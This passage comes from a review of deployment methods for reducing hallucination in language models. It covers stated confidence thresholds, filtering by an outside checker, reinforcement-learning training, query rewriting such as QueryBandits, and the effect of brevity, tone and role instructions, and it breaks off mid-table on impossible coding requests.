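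Moon measured how much the choice changed between those two thresholds in cases where it should have changed, then subtracted how much it changed in cases where it should have stayed the same. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, compared with 0.182 in an abstract version with no question or answer, so a real answer seems to make the rule harder to apply.

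This test doesn't fully isolate whether the models compared the supplied probability with the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so their failures may partly come from discounting that probability. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its failure is better evidence that it didn't apply the threshold.

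It is less clear whether the models made good use of their own confidence. At equal coverage, they withheld somewhat more correct answers than a method based on their own true-or-false judgments of those answers. But the size of the difference varied between checkpoints and depended on how Moon handled answers that changed from one prompt to another.

### Tests on larger models

Small models may be bad at following a stated threshold or penalty, so tests on larger ones matter. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions came from a school mathematics set, a graduate science set and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models answered almost every question,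 whatever the penalty.

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 91%, so it should have abstained on a large share of the questions. At penalties of 10 and above, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

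The prompt may have contributed to this result. Both versions told the model to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which sounds like a request to answer regardless of the penalty.

Earlier tests also found little response to penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that wrong answers would be penalized by 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues go too far in concluding that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none. GPT-5 mini's behavior changed considerably when Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, and Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose.

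The contrast may come from how the prompts stated the rule. Kalai and Kumaran gave the threshold as a percentage, whereas Wang and Mohamadi gave a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. But a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties work about as well as rewards for abstaining, so the format may not be the main reason. The studies also used different questions and models, and none compared all the wordings on one set of frontier models.

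An older study suggests that models can work out whether a gamble is worth taking but fail to apply that reasoning when answering questions. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions. Under one rule, a wrong answer lost a point and a right one gained nothing, so answering could never raise the score. On graduate science questions, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues offered them a gamble with the same possible gains and losses but no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

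Models scored better when separate calls answered the question, estimated the confidence, and compared the expected scores. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 that always refusing would have earned. Listing the same steps in a single prompt hardly helped. When the penalty was small, however, the separate calls lowered scores slightly because the models refused too often. In one sample, a model was 95% sure but refused because a loss of 8 points looked large, although answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

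The small-model results carry over to frontier models only in part. On a harder set of factual questions, none of Moon's four final checkpoints abstained detectably more often at a stated threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did. In three model families, the larger version was also more responsive when Moon supplied the probability. But at both thresholds, the small and frontier models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Stating a threshold will probably have some effect on a frontier model, but its answers may be less accurate than the threshold requires.

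A model that responds to a supplied probability may still respond little to a threshold on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the supplied-probability test, far above the small checkpoints, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points.

None of these studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A deployer can check any model by running the same questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the model abstains about equally often at both, the threshold has little effect. If abstention does change, the deployer can then check whether the accuracy of the questions it answers reaches the stated threshold.

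### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software can compare the model's confidence with the threshold, which is difficult for models to do themselves. The model answers every question, and a separate step estimates the probability that each answer is right. The software then shows only the answers whose probability is above the threshold. Because the software applies the threshold, raising it can never increase the number of answers shown.

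Moon got the estimate by asking the model in a fresh chat whether its proposed answer was true or false, and reading the probability it gave to "true". These raw probabilities were unreliable, so Moon adjusted them using questions with known answers. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the 12 small checkpoints:

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | Accuracy among answers | Outside threshold: answered | Accuracy among answers |
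|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Accuracy rose as the outside threshold rose, while the prompt line produced roughly the same behavior whatever threshold it stated. The outside threshold's lower accuracy at 50% is not a fault, because a deployer who chooses that setting has accepted more errors in return for more answers. At 50%, the outside threshold clearly scored better than the prompt line, mostly because it showed more answers. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of.

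The adjustment is essential. On the final OLMo 3 model at a 75% threshold, the unadjusted probabilities scored −0.887. Adjusting them with 100 labeled questions raised the score to −0.042, using 200 raised it to +0.023, and using all 2,540 raised it to +0.036, so a fairly small set provided most of the benefit.

Those questions also have to resemble the ones users ask. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and applied the same adjustment to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Hollis Audio, the invented shop, should label a few hundred real customer questions instead of using a public test set.

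In a simpler version, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the confidence that the model states in words, and every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam improved. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where answering everything wrongly gives close to −1. But all ten models still scored below zero at those penalties because their stated confidence was too high, averaging 89% for Gemini 3 Flash.

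Training a separate checker can improve the estimate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared three methods on Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%. One put the threshold in the prompt, with two worked examples. Another filtered answers by the model's own adjusted true-or-false score. The last used a "selector", a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, trained on 8,000 labeled answers to recognize correct ones. Averaged over the two thresholds, the results were:

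| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Filter on the model's own score | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter and made fewer errors. At the 85% threshold, the filter showed two answers out of 2,000, while the selector showed about 21%. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, the selector again had the lowest error rate, but all three methods scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted everything on TriviaQA, so this is the same problem Moon found when moving between question sets.

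The error rates are somewhat too high because the grading software accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. In a sample of 150 responses, a human reviewer working with suggestions from ChatGPT found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

A threshold applied by software outside the model therefore gives a deployer more reliable control than a number in the prompt, but it requires an extra step after each answer and a set of labeled questions. It suits short answers that make one claim. A long reply can mix claims of very different reliability, and with only a single probability, the software would have to show or withhold all of them together.

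### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training could teach the model to follow the threshold in its prompt without a checker. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this by putting Kalai and colleagues' rule in every training prompt, drawing a new threshold at random each time, and scoring the model's replies by that threshold. After training, the model's rates of abstention and error hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt.

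*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure largely to a detail of the training method. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A common version of the method also divides each reply's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

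Suppose four of eight replies are right and four are wrong. At a 50% threshold, each right reply scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1. The average is 0 and the spread is 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives adjusted scores of 1 and −1. At a 90% threshold, the replies score 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a spread of 5. The adjusted scores are again 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

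He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. This restored the signal, but the penalty grows without limit as the threshold nears 100%, so a few examples with high thresholds can dominate training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the scores by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised *b* from 0 to 1 over the course of training. At any given threshold, this scales all the scores by the same factor, so the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile stays the same.

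The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy among the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold.

The method helped least with obscure facts, which is a serious limit for a deployer whose main worry is invented facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the requested level, even with a larger model of 30 billion parameters. Ordinary training without a threshold gave practically the same shortfall. He et al. point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, so there are fewer solvable questions for the model to pick out.

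The same explanation fits a result from Terven and colleagues, who also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced their model's coverage by only about 2 percentage points. They didn't divide by the spread, but their scores of 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one match He and colleagues' formula with *b* fixed at 1. He and colleagues found that this setting left the model almost unable to tell thresholds apart.

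If a product always needs the same level of caution, its developers can avoid the problem by training the model with one fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. A single model trained to take the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to changes in it. The penalty can also be too high. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on all of them.

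Other instructions in the prompt can undo the effect of training a model to abstain. Moon trained OLMo 3 on a mix of prompts with a 50% confidence threshold, a 90% threshold or no threshold. When tested at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds followed the order of the thresholds better, but it also answered 93% of questions when the same sentence was added. A deployer who trains a model to abstain therefore has to test it again after adding even a harmless-looking instruction about length.

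## Rewriting the user's question before the model answers

Unlike instructions and thresholds, query rewriting changes the question itself, usually through another call to a language model. This could reduce hallucination because a model that gets a fact wrong under one wording may get it right under another, as Kim and colleagues' paraphrase tests show. But a rewrite that changes the user's meaning can make the model answer the wrong question.

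### What a rewrite can fix

A customer of Hollis Audio, the invented shop, writes, "the guarantee covers water damage so where do i send the earbuds i dropped in the sink". According to the shop's help pages, the guarantee excludes water damage. A good rewriter would split the message into "Does the guarantee cover water damage to earbuds?" and "Where do customers send earbuds for repair under the guarantee?" The model can then check the customer's assumption before giving an address.

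Rewriting can also resolve ambiguity by supplying context. If a customer asks about a pair of headphones and then types "does it work with my mac", the rewriter can replace "it" with the name of the headphones.

A careful rewriting system works in five steps:

1. Decide whether the question needs changing at all.
2. Choose the kind of change, such as splitting the question or naming what "it" refers to.
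3. Write the new question, using the earlier conversation.
4. Check that the new question still asks what the user asked.
5. Send it to the model, or send the original if the check fails.

Rewriting is less risky when the rewritten question is used only for search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short program that searches with the user's question as well as paraphrases, alternative names and a guessed answer. A bad paraphrase may bring in irrelevant pages, but the search still includes the user's own words.

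### QueryBandits

In *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, Cho, Watson and colleagues at JPMorgan (2025) built a system that learns which of five kinds of rewrite suits which question. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries each option often enough to find the best while limiting how often it uses the others. The system judges each rewrite by a score for the model's answer.

| Rewrite | What it does to the question |
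|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning |
| Simplify | Removes nested clauses and complicated syntax |
| Disambiguate | Replaces vague references, such as pronouns |
| Expand | Adds relevant names and attributes |
| Clarify terms | Explains jargon |

Before choosing, the system has GPT-4o mark 17 features of the question as present or absent. Some concern grammar and vocabulary, such as subordinate clauses, negation, superlatives, rare words and words with several meanings. Others concern whether the question is ambiguous, has too much detail, asks for an opinion or depends on specialist knowledge. One feature is whether the question takes an assumption for granted, as the earbuds message does, but none of the five rewrites is designed to challenge the assumption.

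The best-performing version learns by a method known as Thompson sampling. For each rewrite *k*, it keeps 17 weights and predicts

reward = θₖ₁x₁ + θₖ₂x₂ + … + θₖ₁₇x₁₇

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the question has feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm doesn't know the right weights, so it keeps a probability distribution over them. For each new question it draws one set of weights per rewrite at random from these distributions and applies the rewrite with the highest predicted reward. GPT-4o answers the new question, and the algorithm uses the answer's score to update the distribution for that rewrite. Early on, the draws vary widely and the algorithm tries everything. As evidence builds up, it mostly picks the rewrites that have worked on similar questions. For example, it learned that expanding helps with specialist questions and that simplifying does badly on superlatives, probably because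 cutting a word like "largest" removes part of the question.

The score combines three comparisons with a reference answer:

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × word overlap

The judge, another call to GPT-4o, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other two numbers range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the wording matches the reference. Any correct answer therefore scores at least 0.6, and any wrong one at most 0.4. "I don't know" scores about as low as a wrong answer. Because the reward depends on a reference answer, a deployer can't let the algorithm learn from live customers unless someone grades the replies.

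The questions came from 13 public datasets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, arranged into 16 test sets of about 1,050 questions each. Cho and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original wording but got wrong in one to three of five rewordings. They then gave the bandit a reworded version. This selection favors rewriting, because every question had at least one wording that GPT-4o could answer.

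In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues used the original wordings and added the option of leaving the question unchanged. The bandit soon chose that option almost every time. They conclude that GPT-4o had memorized the benchmark questions, but the reason could also be that carefully written questions don't need rewriting. And if these questions had passed the same filter, GPT-4o could already answer all of them, so no rewrite could have helped.

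### What the 87.5% win rate measures

The headline result is an 87.5% win rate over no rewriting. A win means that the answer to the rewritten question scored strictly higher than the answer to the question as it arrived. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, a later version of the paper, also give the accuracy of each method:

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate over no rewriting |
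|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.1% | – |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| Always simplify | 68.2% | 50.1% |
| Always disambiguate | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Always clarify terms | 65.8% | 38.2% |
| Always expand | 61.9% | 27.2% |
| Bandit that ignores the features (EXP3) | 75.6% | 86.5% |
| Bandit that uses the features (Thompson sampling) | 76.6% | 87.5% |

Simplifying the question "won" on half of the questions but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. When both answers are correct, the one worded more like the reference wins. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "Paris" beats "The capital is Paris", although the user learns the same thing from both.

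Most of the bandit's wins must also have come without turning a wrong answer into a right one. Without rewriting, GPT-4o answered about 32% of the questions wrongly, so rewriting could have corrected at most 32%. If the test questions were typical, the bandit won on more than half of them without correcting a wrong answer. The most useful figure is the gain in accuracy, 8.5 percentage points. The paper's other headline figures, improvements of 42.6% over paraphrasing and 60.3% over expanding, are also differences between win rates.

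None of the five fixed strategies, which apply the same kind of rewrite to every question, did better than leaving the question unchanged, and three did worse. Expanding every question lowered accuracy by 6 points. A deployer who uses a fixed strategy can therefore expect little benefit, even on questions selected because their wording caused errors.

The bandit's 8.5-point gain is hard to explain. EXP3 doesn't use the question, so it can only learn which rewrite works best on the whole dataset. With the questions in random order, its expected accuracy can't exceed the best single rewrite's. Picking the best fixed rewrite for each dataset in hindsight gives an average accuracy of 68.9%, yet EXP3 reached 75.6%. With nearly 17,000 questions, that gap is too large to be chance. Something besides the choice of rewrite must have differed between the bandit runs and the fixed ones, so the gain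 isn't good evidence that choosing the right rewrite prevents errors. Using the question's features added only 1 point over EXP3.

The 2026 version reports the same experiment, still on GPT-4o, with more checks on the reward, so it is not an independent replication. There appears to be no independent replication on current models. Other teams tested different rewriters in 2026, and their results are relevant to deciding when to leave a question unchanged, which QueryBandits mostly skips.

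### Deciding which questions to leave alone

Before QueryBandits, some of the same researchers built HalluciBot to predict which questions would lead to hallucination before any model answered them (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024, *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of about 370,000 questions in five "radically different ways" and answer all six versions. If any answer was wrong, they labeled the original question as likely to cause hallucination. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the question. A product could use the prediction to decide which questions to rewrite.

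HalluciBot's predictions were right for 69.5% of new questions. That is a modest improvement over always predicting "hallucination", which would have been right for 59%. The label is also strict, because a question gets it if even one of six answers is wrong. If a model answers a question wrong 5% of the time, at least one of six answers will be wrong about 26% of the time.

Rewriting every question would have lowered accuracy on the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 68.6% of the questions correctly in their original wording, while its accuracy on the rewordings works out at about 63%. For 79.4% of the questions, at least one of the six versions got a correct answer, which is 11 points more than the original wording alone. Much of that difference may come from having more tries rather than from better wording. When Watson and colleagues asked the original question six times, at least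 one answer was correct for 78.3% of the questions. On open questions, with no passage or answer options to help, the results were practically the same (67.3% with the six versions and 67.4% with repetition). A tester should therefore compare rewriting with asking the original question again.

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) measured how often rewriting harmed document search on a set of financial questions. Rewriting harmed 23.6% of the queries when a cautious prompt told the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, and 42.4% when the prompt let it "expand and clarify freely". The study also tested a signal meant to predict which queries a rewrite would harm. The signal scored a little over 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would be a weak basis for deciding when to rewrite.

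Mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewrites that corrected an answer often spelled out a condition the model had overlooked, while those that spoiled a correct answer often shortened the problem too much and lost a quantity or constraint. A prompt to keep the original phrasing and length led to fewer spoiled answers. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in many languages, one of the methods compared spoiled close to 10% of the queries that the model already handled correctly.

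When a model already answers most questions correctly, rewriting the user's question can fix fewer wrong answers and spoil more correct ones. The same is true of having a model check its own draft.

The effect can also reverse from one model to another. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, asked models whether statements were true according to a supplied text, then had each model rewrite both the text and the question. Before rewriting, ChatGPT wrongly denied 47% of the true statements; afterward, it denied 38%. For GPT-4 the rate rose from 26% to 45%, while the share of false statements it accepted fell from 18% to 10%. Rewriting made GPT-4 more likely to answer "false", whether the statement was true or not. These models date from 2023, but the reversal is a good reason to retest a rewriter whenever the answering model changes.

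### What rewriters add and leave out

Users often leave out information a rewriter needs. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied logged ChatGPT conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied with a reply. A rewriter read the conversation, decided whether the user's prompt needed no, some or heavy changes, and listed any assumptions it had to make. When GPT-4o was both rewriter and chatbot, GPT-4o also judged the new reply better than the logged one in 80% of cases and worse in 19%.

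Those figures overstate what rewriting achieved. Users had been dissatisfied with the logged replies, and GPT-4o wrote all the new ones, so some of the improvement may come from a better chatbot or a second try. When Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, its replies won 36% of the comparisons. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, the win rate was 59%. The study compared how helpful the replies were and did not measure which had fewer false statements.

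The researchers also examined 100 of the rewrites by hand. They found possible assumptions about the user in 74, such as that the user had Excel 2016, and judged them very plausible in about two-thirds of those. More plausible assumptions didn't clearly lead to better replies. The rewrite largely kept the user's intent in 74 conversations, kept it "somewhat" in 21, and kept less of it in 5. Rewrites that only tidied or shortened the prompt mostly kept the intent. When rewrites of software prompts lost it, they had often added specifics or a stated goal. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that early in a conversation, when there is little context, the model ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

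Shortening has its own risks, as an older study of rewriting errors shows. Srivastava, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Instances Need More Care*, had GPT-4 answer a question, then had a second model judge the answer and rewrite the prompt if it found a fault. Average performance over 13 datasets rose from 57.5% to 76.4%. The researchers also sorted the rewriter's mistakes into four kinds:

| Mistake | Share of all mistakes |
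|---|---|
| Left out information from the question | 52.7% |
| Added unnecessary constraints | 22.2% |
| Accepted a wrong answer as correct | 18.4% |
| Invented information | 6.7% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the mistakes, not of all rewrites. Inventions made up 6.7% of the mistakes, and omissions were much more common. The table doesn't show how often the rewriter made a mistake. In one case, a patient had high blood pressure, rarely took the prescribed medicine, couldn't breathe comfortably lying down, woke at night short of breath and tired easily. The rewriter reduced the symptoms to "some breath shortness issues".

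In another of their printed examples, narrowing the question seems to have turned a correct answer into a wrong one without anyone noticing. GPT-4 was asked whether Jennifer Lawrence's middle name is similar to the name of one of Martin Scorsese's collaborators, and it answered yes. This was right, because her middle name is Shrader and Paul Schrader wrote the screenplay for Scorsese's *Taxi Driver*. The rewriter marked that answer incorrect and redefined "similar" as having the same letters in the same order, after which GPT-4 answered no.

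Rewriters also fill gaps with plausible details. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness in the style of a clinical case description. Such descriptions normally give the patient's age, and in one group of accounts, 34% of the rewrites added an age the patient had not given. Rewriting still raised average diagnostic accuracy by 2.2 points across 11 models. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would approve the rewriter, even though an invented age could affect a dose calculation. A twelfth model, trained on medical text, mostly failed to produce usable rewrites, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points.

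### A correct answer to a question nobody asked

A rewriter told to simplify might turn the message about the earbuds into "Where do I send earbuds for repair under the guarantee?" The model finds the right help page and gives the correct address. The customer pays to post the earbuds and waits two weeks before learning that the guarantee doesn't cover water damage.

The reply contains no hallucination. The address is correct, and the help page supports it. The rewriter removed the one thing the customer was wrong about, and the model had no reason to bring it up. Whether a test notices depends on which question the grader sees:

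| Reply | Graded against the rewritten question | Graded against the customer's message |
|---|---|---|
| "Send them to our repair center at this address." | Correct | Fails, because the customer still believes the guarantee applies |
| "The guarantee doesn't cover water damage." | Fails, because it gives no address | Correct |

The two graders disagree on both replies. A team that grades against the rewritten question would reward the system for hiding the customer's mistake, so the grader should see the original message and not the rewrite. The grader also needs a separate label for replies that are true but answer a different question, since an ordinary count of hallucinations won't include them.

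Otherwise, Hollis Audio can test the rewriter as it would test an instruction, by running the same real messages with and without it. The test set should include plenty of messages with false assumptions. For each rule on its help pages, the shop can write an extra message in which a customer assumes the opposite.

Someone should also compare each rewrite with the original message, because a changed question sometimes gets an acceptable reply by luck. Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute. In *Rewrite What Matters*, more than 95% of 2,750 rewrites scored above 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to the original, but such a score can stay high when a rewrite drops a single "not" or the words "water damage".

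Annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims had changed. Two people should therefore judge each rewrite separately, using a narrower question than "does it mean the same?" For a shop, they could ask whether a reply that fully answers the rewritten question could still leave the customer doing the wrong thing.

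## Instructions about length, tone and role that increase errors

Deployers add much of their prompt text for reasons other than accuracy. Short answers save money and time, a warm tone suits the brand, and a role such as "you are a senior audio expert" sets the style. Any of these instructions can weaken or cancel an instruction to be truthful. For example, Moon's request for a reply of a few words undid a model's training to abstain.

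### Short answers on the Phare benchmark

The best-known evidence on length comes from Phare, a benchmark developed by Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, ran it on 17 models in English, French and Spanish. It has four hallucination tests:

| Test | What the model receives | Items | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Questions drawn from news sites and Wikipedia | 679 | The answer matches a reference |
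| Misinformation | Questions drawn from satirical articles, asked as if they were serious | 876 | The model doesn't repeat the satire as fact |
| Debunking | Myths, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, stated with varying confidence | 580 | The model rejects the claim or expresses doubt |
| Tools | Requests that need outside software, some with details missing | 698 | The model calls the right tool with the right values |

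One misinformation question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections, though no such plan exists. One model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders, and it gave a code name.

Le Jeune and colleagues varied the system prompt on the misinformation questions. Each question came with one of four neutral prompts or one of four that asked for a short answer. The neutral versions included "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user" and no system prompt at all. The others asked for an answer "briefly", "in a few words" or "in a concise manner".

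Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when the system prompt asked for short answers. According to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*, Gemini 1.5 Pro's resistance to hallucination fell from 84% to 64%, meaning it failed on 36% of the questions instead of 16%. GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%. The request for brevity was in the system prompt, where a real user wouldn't see it, although PC Gamer describes it as coming from the user.

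A model could show "resistance" here and still give a wrong answer. If a question could be taken seriously and only the original answer was a joke, the model passed if it didn't repeat the joke. The figures also apply only to questions built from satire, so they don't mean that asking for brevity makes a fifth of all answers false.

The comparison also used different items for each prompt, 446 with the short one and 430 with the neutral one, so one group may have been harder. But the split was practically the same for every model, and six models showed no significant drop, so an unlucky split is a poor explanation for a fall of 20 points.

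### Does a correction need more space?

Giskard's explanation is that correcting a falsehood takes space. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a good rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and give the right information. A model without room for this can give only a short false answer or a refusal that looks unhelpful. The explanation is plausible, but Giskard didn't test it.

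Limited space may not fully explain the drop. Phare's graders accepted a bare denial, and "No such plan exists" is only four words. Part of the drop may also come from pressure to answer. In English, three of the four short prompts told the model that it "must answer" the question, compared with one of the four neutral prompts. Kalai and colleagues found that such pressure can have a strong effect when they told GPT-5 mini never to abstain.

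A deployer could test the two explanations by adding a line such as "If the question assumes something false, say so in one sentence" to a prompt that asks for short answers. If resistance to hallucination recovers while replies stay short, the errors came more from the lack of permission to correct the user than from the lack of space.

Research on people also suggests that a fairly short rebuttal can still persuade. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 talked to people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Telling it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies, yet belief in the theory fell about as much as with full-length replies. However, GPT-4 was instructed to argue against the theory, so the experiment doesn't show that a model will correct a false belief unprompted.

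Phare's original results are from early 2025 and include no reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) added reasoning models that December and found little or no improvement in hallucination resistance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims stated openly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was built into the question. The new release doesn't repeat the comparison between prompts that ask for short answers and neutral prompts, so it's unclear whether asking for brevity still increases hallucination as much.

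### When brevity helps

Short answers can also be more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. When Hakim told four large models to keep their answers under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension, their accuracy on the 115 problems rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while three small models lost about 3 points. Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

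The 26-point gain is probably an overestimate. Hakim selected these problems because large models had done badly on them, so many other prompt changes might have looked like improvements. The benefit also varied by subject. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead over the large ones grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Hakim's problems all had right answers, while Phare's questions often assumed something made up. Brevity may therefore help when the model only has to give an answer and hurt when it first has to challenge the question.

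Reply length also affects testers' error counts. If each claim in a reply has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a reply with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a reply with ten claims has about a 40% chance. The shorter reply is less likely to contain an unsupported claim, even though the model is no better at keeping to its documents.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tried to correct statistically for answer length on 50 questions with supplied documents. Before the correction, answers limited to one short sentence scored 0.179 higher for faithfulness to the documents than detailed answers did. After it, detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 compared with 0.714 for short ones.

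The length-adjusted figure shouldn't replace the raw one, because the instruction changes the length and users see the short answer as it is. A deployer can instead count the false or unsupported claims in each reply and the facts the customer needed but didn't get.

### Warmth, expertise and sales goals

Requests for a warmer tone can lead a model to add facts. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. Replies of over 600 characters kept about the same number of facts, but for replies of under 200 characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash's edits contained 45% more facts than the originals and Qwen's contained 90% more. The study suggests that models treat short replies as incomplete and fill them in.

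Many of the added facts had no basis in the original. Mistral's precision, the share of facts in the edited reply that were well grounded, was 0.88 for long replies but 0.65 for short ones. Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 regardless of length. The same instruction about tone was therefore fairly safe with Gemini but risky with Mistral, especially when the doctor had written little.

At Hollis Audio, the invented shop, the instruction "Be warm and reassuring" could change the answer "For faulty items, see Repairs" to "Don't worry, we'll fix them free of charge." The shop could explicitly forbid such promises with a line such as "Express sympathy, but promise nothing that the help pages don't state", but it would still have to test that line.

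The effect of expert roles is harder to judge. "You are a world-class physician" gives the model no new facts, though it may help it recall facts it already has. The role could also do harm by encouraging a confident style that makes the model less likely to say "I don't know". Phare's results don't isolate the role's effect, because one neutral version and one short version both begin "You are an expert at answering questions", and Le Jeune and colleagues report only the totals for each group. But they published their code and a set of the questions, so anyone can run those questions with and without the role.

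Some roles come with a goal, such as selling, that conflicts with giving the user a full picture. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an extreme case, an AI told to make people believe a conspiracy theory. An instruction to stick to the truth cut the AI's effect by about two-thirds compared with earlier experiments. People's belief still rose by 8%, partly because the AI picked suggestive facts and left out context. The same instruction didn't noticeably weaken an AI that argued against conspiracy theories.

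A shop assistant told to promote an extended guarantee could mislead customers in the same way. It could truthfully describe how expensive repairs are without mentioning that the customer's existing guarantee covers the fault. Checking each claim against the help pages would not catch this, because such a check doesn't detect omissions.

### Requests that sound like routine work

Products often place the user's words inside a template, such as "Write a reply to this ticket". *Refusing the Impossible*, the September 2026 study of coding requests that can't be fulfilled, suggests that such templates matter. The researchers put each of their 270 impossible requests into one of ten templates and tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Overall, the models wrote made-up code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. The rate of made-up code varied with the template:

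| Template | Made-up code |
|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short example…" | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to…" | 63% |
| "My tech lead asked me to…" | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to…" | 52% |
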